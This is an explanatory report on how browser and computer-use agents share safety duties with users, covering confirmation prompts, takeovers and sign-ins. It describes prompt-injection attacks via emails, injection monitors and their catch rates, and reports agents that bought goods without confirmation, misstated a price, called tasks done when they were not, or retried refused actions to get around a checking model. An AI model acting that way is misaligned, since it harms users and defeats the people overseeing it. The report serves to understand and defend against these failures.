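# How computer-use and browser agent products assign intervention duties to users

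## What these agents do and what they leave to the user

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. A browser agent does this inside a web browser. If a user asks it to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the agent opens a shop's website, searches for the items, clicks on them and fills in the order form. Anthropic released a test version of this ability in October 2024, and OpenAI released a consumer product three months later. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Meta offered agents that keep working after the user has closed the app.

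Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all warn that their agents make mistakes and that outsiders can trick them, so users must help prevent and repair the damage. An intervention duty is anything a vendor expects the user to do to keep the agent's work safe, such as answering a prompt or watching the screen. Vendors assign these duties differently and revise them every few months, so a description of any product is accurate only as of the date of its source page.

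### The agent loop

The AI model in these products operates the computer only through an intermediary program. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation (version of 1 December 2026), describes the process step by step. The program sends the model the user's request and a set of 17 possible actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and scrolling. The model replies with an action, such as a left click at specific pixel coordinates. The program carries out the action and returns the result, often as a new screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next action. This cycle, which Anthropic calls the agent loop, repeats until the model answers without requesting an action or the program reaches a maximum number of rounds. In OpenAI's similar description of Operator, its browser agent of January 2025, the model clicks, scrolls and types until it decides that the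 task is complete or that it needs the user.

The loop doesn't require a person, so whoever builds the product has to add the human check and put it in the right place. Anthropic's model may return several actions in one reply, such as a click, a line of typing and a screenshot, and a single reply can complete a whole multistep operation. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to make the check before each action in the series. (A consequential action changes something outside the session and may be hard to undo, such as a purchase, a sent message or a deletion.) Anthropic also warns that the model sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result, and suggests instructing it to take and assess a screenshot after every step. An agent's report that it has finished may therefore be wrong.

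A chatbot's user can catch an error before acting on it, but an agent may act on its own error first, for example by putting the wrong amount of flour in a cart and perhaps paying for it. As of 26 August 2026, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google's help page for the agent in its Chrome browser, lists possible mistakes that include clicking the wrong button, ordering something without permission and confirming that a task is done when it is not.

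Some errors are caused deliberately by other people. In prompt injection, an agent mistakes text in a page, email or file for an instruction from its user. Agents are exposed to this because they have to read whatever is on the screen in order to work, including text written by strangers. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a 2025 test of a browser extension in which an email posing as a message from an employer claimed that emails had to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and that no further confirmation was necessary. The agent deleted the user's emails while processing the inbox. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) points out that a successful attack can do more harm when the system can act directly.

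Anthropic built 123 such test cases. The attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them, and the new safeguards stopped the email attack. These figures are for a 2025 model. Anthropic ran all the tests in an experimental "autonomous mode", so the figures don't show how many attacks a user answering ordinary prompts would have caught. A later defence relies on the user again. As of 1 December 2026, Anthropic's classifiers (small models that sort content into categories) scan screenshots for likely injections and steer the main model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic will turn this off on request for developers whose product has no human in the loop, presumably because nobody would be there to answer.

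### Five duties in one grocery order

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the launch post for a browser the company has since retired, uses a dinner party as its example. The user gives the agent a recipe, and the agent finds a grocery store, fills a cart and orders delivery. Suppose a user now gives this errand to ChatGPT's cloud browser, as described in the 28 November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

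The user first has to approve actions, which means allowing or refusing what the agent proposes before it acts. By default, ChatGPT requires approval before it opens a new website, so the user has to give one approval before any shopping starts. OpenAI also designed the agent to pause for confirmation before a payment, so another approval comes near the end.

Between these two moments, the agent searches the shop, chooses among brands and sizes, and fills the cart. Most of this is easy to undo, so the agent may not ask the user to confirm it. Watching means following this work as it happens. OpenAI asks users to follow progress in the conversation and to check website addresses and screenshots.

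When users take over, they operate the browser themselves and then hand it back to the agent. Something similar happens at the shop's sign-in page, where the agent pauses and the user types the password into a separate form. If the agent later gets stuck, perhaps on the menu of delivery times, it asks the user to take control of the cloud browser from a phone or computer. The user can also take over without being asked.

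OpenAI tells users to stop the task, which ends the run, if ChatGPT opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information. Users can do this only if they notice the error. A user who is busy in the kitchen will not see that the agent is shopping at a store branch in another city, and so will not stop it.

The user's remaining task is to compare the outcome with the request once the agent has finished. Google's list of possible mistakes includes a wrong quantity and a forgotten item, both easy to find in an order summary. By then the user has to fix the mistake outside the agent, by cancelling the order or calling the shop.

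These duties differ in whether the product or the user has to notice a problem. For approvals and for takeovers requested by the agent, the product signals the user, who can do something else until then. The signal comes only if the product detects that the user is needed. Watching, stopping and checking have no such signal, so they depend on the user's own attention. One duty can also make up for a lapse in another. For example, if a user hasn't watched the agent shop, a confirmation that shows the cart's contents gives them a last chance to catch a wrong quantity, provided they read the list.

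SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, describes this division for cars in its standard J3016, which defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises throughout, ready to correct it whether or not it gives a warning. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under set conditions, and the user need not supervise but must respond to a request to intervene. At Level 4, the user need not respond, because the system can bring the car to a safe state by itself. A browser agent that pauses for approval resembles Level 3, except that a grocery order can usually wait, while the user of a car at speed has only seconds to respond. An agent whose user has to catch its unannounced mistakes resembles Level 2, and the errand above involves both duties.

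### The products, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced the earliest of these products as a public beta. Developers have to build their own application around it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also offers the same Claude tools. The 2025 products were ready to use. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced a research preview for US subscribers to the company's Pro plan, and ChatGPT agent absorbed Operator six months later. Anthropic began its Chrome pilot with 1,000 subscribers on 26 August 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

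OpenAI has withdrawn all three of its 2025 agents. Its help article *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that the product is no longer available, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working. Their successor is ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) described as an agent that can keep working on a project for hours.

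Two personal agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, followed within weeks of each other. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent with its own computer in the cloud, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that the user can see its browser. Dots also run on cloud computers. Bonifacic (2026) covered their 29 September launch for Engadget in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that users can write their own rules for when a Dot must ask permission.

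| Product | Maker | Released | Where it runs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Anthropic | 22 October 2024 | An environment the developer controls | Available, 1 December 2026 |
| Operator | OpenAI | 23 January 2025 | Remote browser | Retired |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 17 July 2025 | Remote computer | Retired |
| Claude for Chrome | Anthropic | 26 August 2025 | Local browser | Pilot at release |
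| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | 21 October 2025 | Local browser | Retired |
| Comet | Perplexity | By November 2025 | Local browser | In use, November 2025 |
| Gemini in Chrome auto browse | Google | January 2026 | Local browser; sometimes remote | Gradual release, 26 August 2026 |
| ChatGPT Work | OpenAI | 9 July 2026 | Remote browser; user's computer | Available, 28 November 2026 |
| Muse | Meta | 8 September 2026 | Remote computer | Available in the US, September 2026 |
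| Dots | OpenAI | 29 September 2026 | Remote computer | Available, November 2026 |

Shops can limit which tasks these agents finish. Business Standard reports that Amazon sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter over its Comet browser in November 2025 and blocked Muse within weeks of its launch. When a site blocks the agent, the task goes back to the user, and OpenAI advises users to try another website or open the page in an ordinary browser. Financial Express wrote in November 2026 that DoorDash and Uber had seen relatively few orders from AI agents, so people may still use agents to order groceries less often than launch posts imply.

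### Local and remote browsers

A local browser runs on the user's device with the user's sign-ins. A remote browser, or cloud browser, runs on the vendor's machines and can keep running when the user's device is off. The choice determines which accounts the agent can reach from the start and whether anyone has to be present.

An agent that works in the user's local browser inherits much of the user's access. Google states (26 August 2026) that auto browse can reach the same sites as the user, including those where the user has already signed in. If an injected instruction fools such an agent, the agent may already have access to the user's email. Atlas also worked in the user's own browser, but OpenAI offered a logged-out mode in which the agent ignored existing cookies and did not access the user's accounts without specific approval.

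As of 28 November 2026, ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its own cookies and sessions and uses none of the sign-ins on the user's device, so the user must sign in separately at each site that requires it. Those sessions persist for later tasks until they expire or the user clears them. After months of use, the browser may be signed in to a fair number of accounts, and the user can easily forget to clear them. As of September 2026, Meta puts the credentials a user shares into secure storage on Muse's cloud computer, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

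According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* (21 July 2026), the built-in browser keeps its own state, separate from the user's Chrome sign-ins. A task that needs the user's existing Chrome profile has to go through a separate Chrome extension. OpenAI tells users to review the active account before they let ChatGPT continue.

A remote browser also makes it easy to run tasks while the user is not watching. ChatGPT's cloud browser continues after the user has turned off the phone, and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase. The user is unlikely to press stop during an unattended run, so the remaining protections are these approvals and a check afterwards. Meta supports that check with a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do. Agents that run locally can also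 work unattended. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced a function that works through tasks in the background on the user's own desktop, on a schedule if the user wishes.

In Google's products, a task can move from the user's local browser to a remote one run by Google. Gemini Spark, an agent that can use auto browse, works in the local browser only while the device and Chrome stay awake. If the user shuts the laptop, Spark might finish the task in the remote browser. The task can also move after the user presses Stop in Chrome's side panel, because Gemini then looks for another way to continue and may choose the remote browser or a different tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press a different Stop button, in Spark's own text box. A user who knows only the side panel button could believe that a grocery order is cancelled while Spark continues it in the remote browser.

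### What vendors' documents can establish

Almost everything public about these duties comes from the vendors. Their help pages and launch posts describe intended behaviour. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "is designed to" request confirmation before consequential actions, and Google writes that Gemini "aims to" ask. This wording describes a goal without showing how often the agent meets it, and Google acknowledges that its agent sometimes fails by warning about purchases made without permission. Help pages can also be out of date. OpenAI's article still lists monthly message limits in the present tense, below a notice that ChatGPT agent is no longer available.

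Interface text, the wording of prompts and buttons, is evidence of what users read while using the product. It reaches people who have never opened a help page, and it determines what information they can base a decision on. A user can judge an order from a prompt that shows the items and the total, but not from one that only asks to continue.

Terms of service assign responsibility for the result, whatever the agent was supposed to do. Help pages sometimes do this too. Google's help page for auto browse tells users that they are responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, including unexpected purchases.

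## Confirmation prompts before consequential actions

A confirmation prompt pauses the agent so the user can allow or refuse a named action. It is often the last chance to prevent an unexpected purchase. It works only if the agent recognises that the action needs approval and describes it well enough for the user to spot a mistake.

### How an agent comes to ask

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the product's safety testing, is the best early account of how a vendor chose which actions need approval. OpenAI separated tasks, which are the user's goals, from actions, which are the steps the model takes to reach them. It sorted tasks and actions by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result. Buying shoes is a task, and its actions include searching for shoes, opening the checkout page and completing the purchase. Searching for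 the wrong pair does no harm, but an order for the wrong pair is a nuisance to undo, so the policy required a safeguard for the purchase.

Under this policy, Operator was supposed to ask before finalising any action that affects "the state of the world", such as sending an email, deleting a calendar event or making a financial transaction. The rule did not cover scrolling, comparing or filling a cart. OpenAI barred Operator from some tasks, such as buying or selling stocks.

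The model itself had to recognise these moments. If a screenshot showed that its next click would place an order, it had to request the user's confirmation before clicking. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a second version of Operator, built on its o3 model, whose training data included examples of where to confirm and where to refuse. This design is weak because one misreading can cause both the mistake and the missing prompt. If the model mistakes an order button for a link to the price summary, it will click the button without requesting confirmation.

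Until March 2026, OpenAI trained its models with a single built-in confirmation policy, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to follow a written policy instead, which it supplies in the system message, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's request. OpenAI can edit this policy as soon as it finds a problem, and developers who build on the model can supply their own rules. The same method could let users make the policy stricter in some areas, though OpenAI didn't offer that at the time. OpenAI's later Dots do let users write such rules. The model still has to recognise from the screen that a rule applies.

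A separate check can also pause the agent. Operator had a monitor that examined the screen for prompt injections and halted the run if it suspected one. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor caught 76 of 77 attempted attacks and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. After one testing session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 79 to 99 per cent in a day. But the monitor looked only for prompt injections, so it would not have stopped the agent from ordering the wrong shoes.

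Ordinary program code can apply some confirmation rules without interpreting the page. One example is the default rule of ChatGPT's cloud browser, which is to ask before each new website. Saved passwords may be a similar case. Google says (26 August 2026) that Gemini in Chrome asks for permission before it uses Google Password Manager to sign in, but only that it "aims to ask" before sending messages or submitting forms. The wording may differ because a password manager can withhold a login until the user agrees. A button marked "Continue" is harder for a fixed rule to handle, because it might open the next page of a form or submit the form.

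### What the user sees and can answer

OpenAI published two of Operator's ordinary prompts. In one, the user had asked for an email requesting a password reset. Operator replied that it had drafted the email, named the recipient and asked, "Would you like me to send it?" In the other, the user wanted to delete every email under a Gmail label for GitHub notifications. Operator replied that it had selected them all and was about to delete them, and asked whether to proceed. Both prompts name the action and its object. The deletion prompt doesn't give the number of emails, so a user who expects to delete forty would have to check the screen to find out if the label contained four thousand.

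A third prompt shows how much the wording depends on the model's understanding. The user had asked Operator to check an inbox that contained a prompt injection. Operator reported an email "from you" with a link to a survey that the user had supposedly asked it to complete, and asked whether to open the link and take the survey. OpenAI presents this as an attack that its safeguards mitigated, since the agent stopped before acting, but the prompt repeated the attacker's story to the user as fact. A user who had asked only for an inbox check would probably notice, but one with several tasks running at once might assume that the survey belonged to one of them.

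The simplest answers to a prompt are yes and no. Gemini Agent is an experimental Google product that works in a remote browser. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* (version of 11 March 2026) describes Confirm and Decline buttons for each task in the plan and for all tasks at once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that when ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation, the user could also correct a mistake or redirect it. This is useful when, for example, a grocery order has the wrong quantity but the user still wants the groceries. Some products also accept an answer that covers later actions of the same kind.

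Vendors document less about what happens after a user refuses an action. Google's help page mentions the Decline button but doesn't describe what Gemini Agent does next. An agent should drop the action or look for a safer alternative, but the persistence that helps it work around a broken menu could also lead it to try the refused action another way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related test in which a checking model, rather than a person, refused the action. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, tried to get around the refusal in 5 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, made no such attempts.

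The user may also not answer. As of 22 July 2026, OpenAI writes that a cloud browser task running in the background pauses if ChatGPT needs confirmation. According to its entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of agents, ChatGPT agent could in some cases proceed without the feedback it had asked for. This may apply only to questions about the task, because checking out a shopping cart required the user's input, according to the same entry.

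### Operator's errors and its recall

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight within a few minutes. In the other five, which were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, the model sent an email to the wrong recipient, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

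OpenAI reported that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by approximately 90 per cent, but did not explain the calculation. It also tested the finished model on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and found that the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92 per cent of the cases that needed it. OpenAI may have based the first figure on a similar rate, because a user who refused every mistaken action that came with a prompt would prevent about 92 per cent of the mistakes. The 90 per cent estimate therefore seems to assume that users read every prompt and catch every error, and those who approve out of habit would get less protection.

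Even with an attentive user, missed prompts add up. Suppose a month of errands includes ten actions that need a prompt, and the agent asks with probability 0.92 each time, independently. The chance that it asks all ten times is 0.92^10, or about 0.43, so there is about a 57 per cent chance that at least one action gets no prompt.

The real figure may well differ from 57 per cent, because misses are unlikely to be independent. The agent's recall averages 92 per cent, but it may be reliable in some categories and poor in others. Suppose its recall were 100 per cent in half of the categories and 84 per cent in the rest, which still averages 92. A user whose ten actions all fell in the reliable half would get every prompt, while a user whose actions all fell in the other half would have an 83 per cent chance of missing at least one. The average chance for these two users is about 41 per cent,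 well below 57. Repeated errands have a similar effect, since an agent that recognises a shop's checkout page once will probably recognise it again.

Misses could be more common outside testing, because real websites vary more than a test set can. OpenAI also warned that people might use Operator in new ways after release and that it might make different kinds of errors then.

A missed prompt does no harm if the action was correct. OpenAI's test found five serious errors in 100 tasks. If each task had one action that needed a prompt, and errors were independent of missed prompts, then multiplying the 5% error rate by the 8% rate of missed prompts gives about four tasks in 1,000 that would end in a serious error the user never had a chance to refuse. The true rate is probably higher, because a model that has misread the page is more likely both to act wrongly and to fail to ask.

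Recall also doesn't measure unnecessary prompts. An agent that asked before every click would score 100 per cent but be too tedious to use. In a weblog post about the launch demonstration, Simon Willison noted that Operator frequently asked users for confirmation, which he called understandable caution. OpenAI's system card for Operator has no figure for how often the agent asked unnecessarily.

### How the scores have moved

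OpenAI repeated the test on the o3 version of Operator in May 2025 and reported a rate of 94 per cent. The new version asked before every financial transaction in the set. Two months later, ChatGPT agent scored 91.0 per cent. OpenAI had probably changed the test or its grading, because the scores it published alongside for the two versions of Operator were also lower than before, at 90.8 and 92.1 per cent. It called the 91.0 per cent an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were false negatives, presumably cases in which the agent had asked and the grader missed it.

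The July 2025 card also gave separate scores for the most dangerous actions. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before all of the financial transactions and permission changes, such as changes to who may open a shared document, and before 99.9 per cent of the high-stakes communications.

OpenAI introduced a new version of the test with GPT-5.4 Thinking and used it again in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the card for the GPT-5.6 models.

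| Model or product | System card | General or overall score | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | Not given | Not given |
| Operator, o3 version | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
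| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The two Operator rows come from the same test, and the score rose slightly between them. The three 2026 rows come from the newer test, and their scores barely differ. Across all seven models OpenAI ran on the newer test, including two older models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, the general score stayed between 91 and 94 per cent, while payments and high-stakes communications scored between 98 and 100 per cent. OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases next to these scores, so the drop from 100 to 98 per cent for payments could be due to chance. Missed prompts are more common in the general category, which presumably covers everything less critical than a payment or an important message.

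In September 2026, OpenAI also reported how often its models' runs ended in harm, with and without its written confirmation policy. In tests for the GPT-6 Astra card, it placed the models in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, browsing and sales. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, but each could be completed safely. Harm included unauthorised transactions and data leaks. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful runs fell from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. Astra had few harmful runs left to prevent, perhaps because OpenAI had already trained it to take care over consequential actions.

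The policy reduced unauthorised purchases much more than privacy breaches. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent, but its rate of data leaks fell only from 14.1 to 8.8 per cent. Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3 per cent without the policy and 4.5 per cent with it. One likely reason is that a purchase usually has a final button where the agent can stop and ask, whereas private information can leak whenever the agent types into a page, with no obvious point at which to ask. The tests were designed to provoke mistakes, so the percentages don't describe everyday use, but they suggest that the 90 per cent reduction OpenAI reported for Operator would not hold for every model or every kind of harm.

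### The egg purchase

In early 2025, Operator made a purchase without asking the user to confirm it. Geoffrey A. Fowler, a columnist for The Washington Post, had asked it to look for cheap eggs. *Incident 1028*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes his request as a price comparison. Operator bought a dozen eggs and had them delivered, for a total of $31.43.

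The AI Incident Database also holds a copy of Fowler's column. He had given Operator his logins for grocery delivery services and hadn't considered that his credit cards were saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved its search to Instacart. He walked away while it clicked around. A few minutes later, he got an alert from his credit card app that he had just made a purchase.

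In its policy, OpenAI's standard example of an action that needs a safeguard was completing a purchase. According to the NZ Herald's version of the column, the company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI also committed to improving them, according to the incident entry. The perfect score for financial transactions in May 2025 suggests that it did, at least on OpenAI's own test set.

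A single purchase can't show how often such failures happened, though a system with 92 per cent recall will produce some. Operator may have failed to ask because it took Fowler's remark about adding eggs to check the final price as permission to order, but that is a guess. The other safeguards didn't help either. At launch, OpenAI said Operator would ask the user to take over for payment details, but Fowler's card was already saved, so there were none to enter. Fowler could have stopped the order only if he had stayed to watch.

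### Which actions trigger a prompt

The products available in 2026 differ in the actions they cover and in how firmly their makers commit to asking.

| Product and date of description | Messages | Web forms | Data changes | Bookings and events | Purchases | Sensitive sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome auto browse (Google), 26 August 2026 | Aims to ask | Aims to ask | Aims to ask | Aims to ask before scheduling events | May ask the user to take over | Aims to ask if the site holds highly sensitive financial or health data |
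| Gemini Agent (Google), 11 March 2026 | Designed to ask | Designed to ask | Designed to ask | Designed to ask before scheduling events | Designed to ask | Unclear |
| ChatGPT cloud browser (OpenAI), 22 July 2026; last two columns 28 November 2026 | Designed to ask if hard to undo or a commitment | Same condition | Same condition | Same condition | Designed to ask | Asks by default before any new site |
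| Muse (Meta), September 2026 | Asks before sending email | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Asks | Unclear |
| Computer use tool (Anthropic), 1 December 2026 | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |

Google lists types of action that call for confirmation, while OpenAI gives a general condition (22 July 2026). ChatGPT should ask before an action that may be difficult to undo or that creates a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. A list is easier for users to predict and for a model to apply, whereas a condition can cover cases that a list omits but depends on the model's judgment in each case. For example, OpenAI suggests using the cloud browser to request quotes from businesses through public forms. Gemini should ask before submitting such a form because Google's list includes web forms. Under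 OpenAI's condition, a quote request might not count as a commitment, so ChatGPT could send the request and the user's phone number without asking.

Rules for purchases change quickly and differ even between one company's products. In July 2026, ChatGPT's cloud browser could not make payments, and tasks stopped at the payment page. By 28 November, OpenAI had designed it to pause for confirmation before a payment. Google's Gemini Agent should ask for confirmation before a purchase, while Google's auto browse may ask the user to take over and finalise the transaction.

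Auto browse should ask the user before it accesses a site with highly sensitive financial or health data, even if the user only wants it to read something there. It should also ask before it starts a task. Gemini Spark asks for confirmation before every task that involves web browsing.

The phrase "aims to ask" doesn't guarantee a prompt, and Google introduces its examples with "like", so its list isn't complete. Google also warns that auto browse may make purchases without permission, even though finalising a transaction is one of the steps for which it may ask the user to take over. Users therefore can't assume that nothing important has happened just because they saw no prompt. Auto browse also sometimes hands over a step that it could normally do itself.

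### What the user has to check

As of 22 July 2026, OpenAI tells users that before they confirm an action in the cloud browser, they should check the website, the intended recipient, the item, service, date or reservation, any change to a price or an account, and the action ChatGPT proposes to take. Users have to compare each of these with their original request, which they need to remember or look up.

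Operator's five serious errors show how hard it can be for users to catch mistakes at a confirmation prompt. A user could catch the email to the wrong recipient if the prompt gave the full address and the user knew the right one. The wrong food item would be easy to spot if the prompt named the dish. The medication reminder is riskier, since a date that is off by one day looks plausible. The two bulk removals of labels might be the hardest to catch, because the user would need to see which emails the agent had selected, and a short question in a chat can't show hundreds of them.

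The prompt may also contain false information. In the column that the NZ Herald published, Fowler reported that Operator gave the total for his eggs as $19.68, almost $12 less than he paid. He thought Instacart's checkout screen had probably obscured some fees. If Operator had asked before buying, it might well have quoted the same wrong total, and a user who carefully compared it with a $20 budget would have approved the purchase. A confirmation that the agent writes from its own reading of the page can't correct an error in that reading, so the user would have to check the page itself.

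Even an accurate prompt leaves out most of what the agent did before it appeared. A user approving a flight sees the one the agent chose but not a cheaper one it overlooked. The prompt also leaves out the information the agent has already shared. Google warns that Gemini chooses which sites to use for a task and may share the user's personal information with them, so several companies may have the user's details before a final confirmation appears.

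An earlier approval avoids this problem but gives the user less information. Auto browse first shows a plan, and the user presses Start Task if it looks right. Google asks users to check at this point that Gemini has understood the request, the page and their personal information. The user can still remove a detail that no website should receive. But the agent hasn't yet searched for anything, so the plan can't show the final price or whether the restaurant has a table.

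Users also need to know whether their answer took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI listed a fault on iPhones and iPads that could make a task appear paused after the user had approved an action. It also listed a fault that occasionally left the final screenshot blank even though the task was complete. OpenAI advised users to review the result before trying again. A user who assumed the task had failed could send the same enquiry twice.

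## Sign-ins, payments and tasks handed back to the user

At a confirmation prompt, the user makes a decision and the agent then carries out the step. In a takeover, the user carries out the step, for example by typing a password or solving a puzzle. Vendors have also barred their agents from some steps, such as bank transfers, which the user has to do without the agent.

### How a takeover works

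Google's instructions for auto browse in Chrome (26 August 2026) describe how a user takes over a task and hands it back. Gemini may ask the user to take over for certain steps, including creating an account, by showing a notification at the top of the browser. The user clicks "Check your task", goes to the tab where the agent was working and clicks "Take over task". After completing the step, the user returns to the chat and clicks "Resume" or "Give back task". A user who sees something going wrong can take over in the same way at any time.

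With a remote browser, the page is open on the vendor's machine, so the user first needs a way to reach it. As of 28 November 2026, a user who wants to step in says so in the chat, and ChatGPT replies with a link to the cloud browser. OpenAI explains how to take control this way but not how to give it back.

The agent normally works by looking at the screen, so users may wonder whether it can read a password they type during a takeover. OpenAI said in its launch post for Operator that the agent neither collected nor took screenshots of what the user entered in takeover mode. For the cloud browser, OpenAI promises only that the model can't see a username or password entered through a special sign-in form, and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. OpenAI's help page makes no such promise about what the user types after taking control through the link, so a user who takes over because the form has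 failed can't tell whether the password is still private. Google doesn't state whether Gemini reads the tab during a takeover, although Chrome's history uses an icon to mark the sites that Gemini has visited.

When the user returns control, the agent presumably takes a new screenshot and continues from the page's current state. If the user has left a delivery address on the page, the agent can read it.

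In July 2026, ChatGPT's cloud browser ended the task if a site required a sign-in or a payment. According to OpenAI, it was designed to return the page or its source for the user to review. The remote browser that Google's Gemini Spark may use waits for the user to sign in, then continues the task. Waiting preserves more of the agent's work. If the agent had filled a cart before the task ended, the user would probably have to fill it again, because a remote browser and the user's own browser keep separate cookies.

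### Why an agent hands back a step

Vendors have users enter passwords and card numbers themselves to keep them secret. An agent that never sees a password can't reveal it to a website that tricks it. But the user has to be available when the login page appears, and may also need a phone for a two-factor code.

Other steps require proof that a person is present, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from bypassing such checks, according to its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* (August 2026). If the user solves the puzzle and then hands the page back, the program finishes the user's task, but the website loses some of the protection it wanted because it has confirmed only that a person was there for the puzzle.

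Websites could instead admit agents knowingly. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* (August 2026), the cloud browser adds a cryptographic signature to its requests so that sites can verify that the requests come from ChatGPT. Many sites may still prefer to block agents, and a signature doesn't help an agent there. Business Standard reports that since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare, which provides security for a large part of the web, has by default blocked agents from pages with advertisements on newly registered sites. Site owners can change this setting.

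Legal commitments are another reason for a takeover. Google's examples are finalising a financial transaction, accepting terms of service and creating an account. Taking over gives the user a chance to read the terms before accepting them. But Google writes only that Gemini "may ask" for a takeover at these points, so the user can't rely on being asked every time.

The remaining takeovers happen because the agent has failed, for instance at a menu it can't open. These are harder to predict, since they depend on the website and the model rather than on a rule. The user has to take over mid-task and work out what the agent has already done. Gemini sometimes hands over steps that it could do itself.

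### How sign-in changed

When Operator needed a login, the user had to take control of the remote browser, type the password and give control back. This kept the password from the model, but the user also had to judge whether the login page was genuine.

Chrome already stores many users' passwords, so Google could automate signing in. With the user's permission, Google Password Manager signs in for Gemini without sharing the password with it. This can also protect against imitation sites, since a password manager normally fills in a login only at the address where the user saved it. But Gemini can later enter the account without the user. Users can review and delete the sites they have allowed in the password manager's settings. Deleting a site there may not keep Gemini out of the account, because auto browse can also use any site where the user is already signed in, so the user should probably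 sign out of the account in Chrome as well.

OpenAI began with a much stricter rule for ChatGPT's cloud browser. As of 22 July 2026, the browser couldn't accept credentials, use a password manager or sign in to any site. OpenAI suggested it for tasks on public pages, such as checking whether a restaurant had a table. An attacker who tricked this browser couldn't have used it to enter the user's accounts, but the rule excluded much of the tedious work people might want to delegate. By 28 November, OpenAI's examples included comparing plans in the user's utility account and reconciling invoices in accounting software.

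OpenAI lifted the restriction on 25 August 2026, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reported the next day. When the agent reaches a supported login page, it pauses, and a second model checks the request and the destination of the user's information for signs of phishing. If the request passes, ChatGPT shows the sign-in form with the website's address and a preview, and the user can inspect the live site before typing anything. The password goes directly to the remote browser, and the agent continues with the signed-in account.

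The second model matters because an agent that has followed an injected instruction to a fake shop can't be relied on to detect that the shop's login page is also fake. A separate check could catch the mistake, unless the same page misleads both models. OpenAI's help page gives no figure for how often the check succeeds, and it still tells users to examine the address and the preview themselves.

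#### What remains after the password

The form protects the password better than it protects the account. After a sign-in, the cloud browser keeps a session cookie, a small file that tells the website the user has already logged in. Notebookcheck points out that this cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor, so the agent can return weeks later without asking the user. If an injected instruction misled the agent on one of these visits, the agent would already have access to the account. OpenAI also designed ChatGPT to ask before consequential actions, but reading private messages, for example, might not count as one.

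To sign the agent out, the user has to open ChatGPT's settings, find the cloud browser's data and delete the cookies for one site or for all sites. Notebookcheck warns that users can't do this from the website itself. Clicking "Log out" in their own browser ends only that browser's session, and the cloud session may continue.

This is easier to follow in the built-in browser of ChatGPT's desktop app, because the browser runs on the user's own computer. As of July 2026, the user signs in on the page itself and can clear the logged-in status in the app's settings. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may suggest the Chrome extension instead for some tasks. The extension spares the user a sign-in but gives the agent access to an account the user opened for personal use.

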